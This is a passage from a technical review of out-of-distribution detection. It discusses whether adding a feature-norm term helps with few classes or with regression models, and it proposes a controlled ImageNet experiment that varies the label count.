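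Detection was poor overall. With three training classes, the median AUROC of energy ranged from 0.530 to 0.673 across the datasets. Mulder and colleagues attribute this to noisy signals, which leave the network uncertain even about familiar movements.

Mulder and colleagues tried clipping large activations, which works when OOD inputs produce unusually high ones. It rarely helped, and they noticed that activations were often higher for ID inputs than for OOD inputs. A norm term would then have the right sign in these networks, even with only two or three classes. They didn't compute the norm as a score, so we don't know how well it would separate ID from OOD inputs.

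A trend across larger class counts can be a poor guide to results with only a few classes. Monte Carlo dropout, which averages many predictions made with different neurons switched off at random, became more useful as classes were added in Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier's experiments. It improved the best result on one of eight OOD sets for CIFAR-10, on four for CIFAR-100 and on all eight for TinyImageNet. But it also had the highest average AUROC of the seven scores that Mulder and colleagues tested with three classes, where this trend would suggest poor results.

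Text tasks don't offer a cleaner comparison, because Hendrycks and Gimpel's two-class test on film reviews and Ren and colleagues' test on user requests use different models and different scores. Neither test adds a norm term.

Medical images raise a similar problem. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier describe OpenMIBOOD, a medical benchmark on which scores computed from features mostly beat scores computed from probabilities. Medical datasets tend to have fewer classes than the usual photograph datasets, but their images also vary less. Either difference could favour feature scores, which include both scores that use the norm and scores that remove it.

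### Regression models, which have no classes

*MOOD* (Yu, Pasarkar and Dieng, 2026) tested 15 post-hoc scores on networks that predict a number instead of a class. The networks estimate properties of materials, such as the refractive index, from atomic structure. Each test separated one group of materials, such as oxides or cubic crystals, from the rest, then used the larger part as training data and the smaller part as OOD data. Five properties, four network designs and 15 ways of splitting the materials gave 264 usable settings.

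The norm had an average AUROC of 0.500, but the other scores barely did better, so this is weak evidence that a norm is useless without classes. The best score, a cosine to the nearest training example, averaged 0.531. The Mahalanobis distance averaged 0.513, and the nearest-neighbour distance on normalised features averaged up to 0.512. The norm was the best of the 15 scores in about 23 settings, but with almost everything near 0.5, this could easily be luck.

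Probes like those in the previous section averaged 0.543 and did no better than chance on three of the five properties. For those three, the networks' features apparently didn't contain the difference between in-distribution and out-of-distribution inputs, so we can't use these tests to judge a norm score. For refractive index and shear modulus, the linear probe reached about 0.60, compared with 0.569 and 0.560 for the cosine. These two properties are more useful for testing a detector, but even there the signal was weak.

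A regression network also differs from a classifier in its loss, not only in the number of classes. Cross-entropy rewards a longer feature vector when the prediction is already correct, but a regression loss doesn't, because it penalises a prediction that is too large just as it penalises one that is too small. An uninformative norm in a regression model therefore doesn't imply one in a two-class model.

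The size of the network's errors predicted detection better. In the 153 settings where the average error was larger on OOD materials than on ID materials, doubling the ratio of OOD error to ID error was associated with an AUROC about 0.18 higher for the cosine score. This result and the brain-signal study both suggest that detection depends on how the network performs its own task, so any comparison of class counts has to take that performance into account.

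### A design that would isolate class count

An experiment could separate these influences by giving the same training images 2, 10 or 100 labels. ImageNet is suitable because it has enough classes to keep some aside as OOD data. For example, a researcher could choose ten groups, such as dogs, birds and vehicles, with ten classes in each. The hundred classes provide the fine labels, the ten groups the middle level, and a split into living and non-living things the two-class task. The experiment would then proceed as follows:

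1. **Train on identical images.** Train the same architecture from random initial weights at all three levels, for the same number of steps and with several random seeds. A pretrained network, like the one Huang and Li used, may already contain fine distinctions that two labels would never have taught it.
2. **Use the same test images at every level.** Include unfamiliar members of known groups, such as new dog breeds, as well as objects from none of the groups and images from other domains. Results for these types need separate reporting, because the same detector can do very well on foreign images and very badly on withheld classes, as the frozen teacher of Yang, Kar and colleagues did.
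3. **Run every score with and without the norm.** These include the norm alone, the cosine, the raw and normalised distances, and the logit scores. Each distance or cosine then gets a standardised norm term with the same weight at every level.
4. **Compare the gains.** For each number of labels $K$, compute
$$G(K) = \text{AUROC}_{\text{with norm}}(K) - \text{AUROC}_{\text{without norm}}(K).$$
The claim predicts that $G(2)$ is zero or negative and that $G(100)$ is positive.

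The number of labels affects a distance score by shaping the features during training and by determining how many class means the score uses. A two-class network scored with two means might do badly only because a single mean is a poor summary of fifty kinds of animal. Computing each distance in every network with 2 means and again with 100 would separate the two effects. Since all the images have fine labels, the researcher can calculate 100 means even for a network that wasn't trained on those labels.

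The researcher also needs to measure accuracy on a common scale, because separating two groups is easier than separating a hundred classes. The researcher can convert every network's predictions to the two-group level, since a prediction of "beagle" counts as "living thing". Comparing networks at training stages where their two-group accuracy is equal would show whether the gain from the norm still depends on the number of labels.

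Whether the labels are meaningful or arbitrary may matter as much as how many there are. Park and colleagues made a network memorise individual images by giving it random labels, whereas a natural split lets a network ignore most details. Repeating the two-class and ten-class runs with random groupings of the hundred classes would test whether the type of grouping matters. A random split that puts beagles with lorries and poodles with ships still has only two labels, but the network has to learn much finer distinctions to predict them. If $G(2)$ is much larger for random groupings than for natural ones, the variety of distinctions matters more than the number of classes.

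It would also help to vary the weight on the norm, including negative values. If the best weight in the two-class network is close to zero, the norm adds little to the distance, as we would expect if the distance already covers what the norm measures. If the best weight is clearly negative, OOD images have longer feature vectors than the distance alone would suggest, and a norm term with the usual sign makes detection worse. Because these weights are chosen using OOD data, they should serve only to explain the result, and the main comparison should use the fixed weight from step 3.

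The difference between $G(100)$ and $G(2)$ may be small, so the experiment needs enough seeds to detect it. If each gain has a standard deviation of 0.01 across seeds, an experiment with five seeds per level can't reliably distinguish a difference smaller than about 0.015 from chance. With twenty seeds, that threshold is about 0.006. Gains in AUROC also shrink near a perfect score, as they did for Zhu and He, so the OOD sets should be hard enough to leave room for improvement at all three levels.
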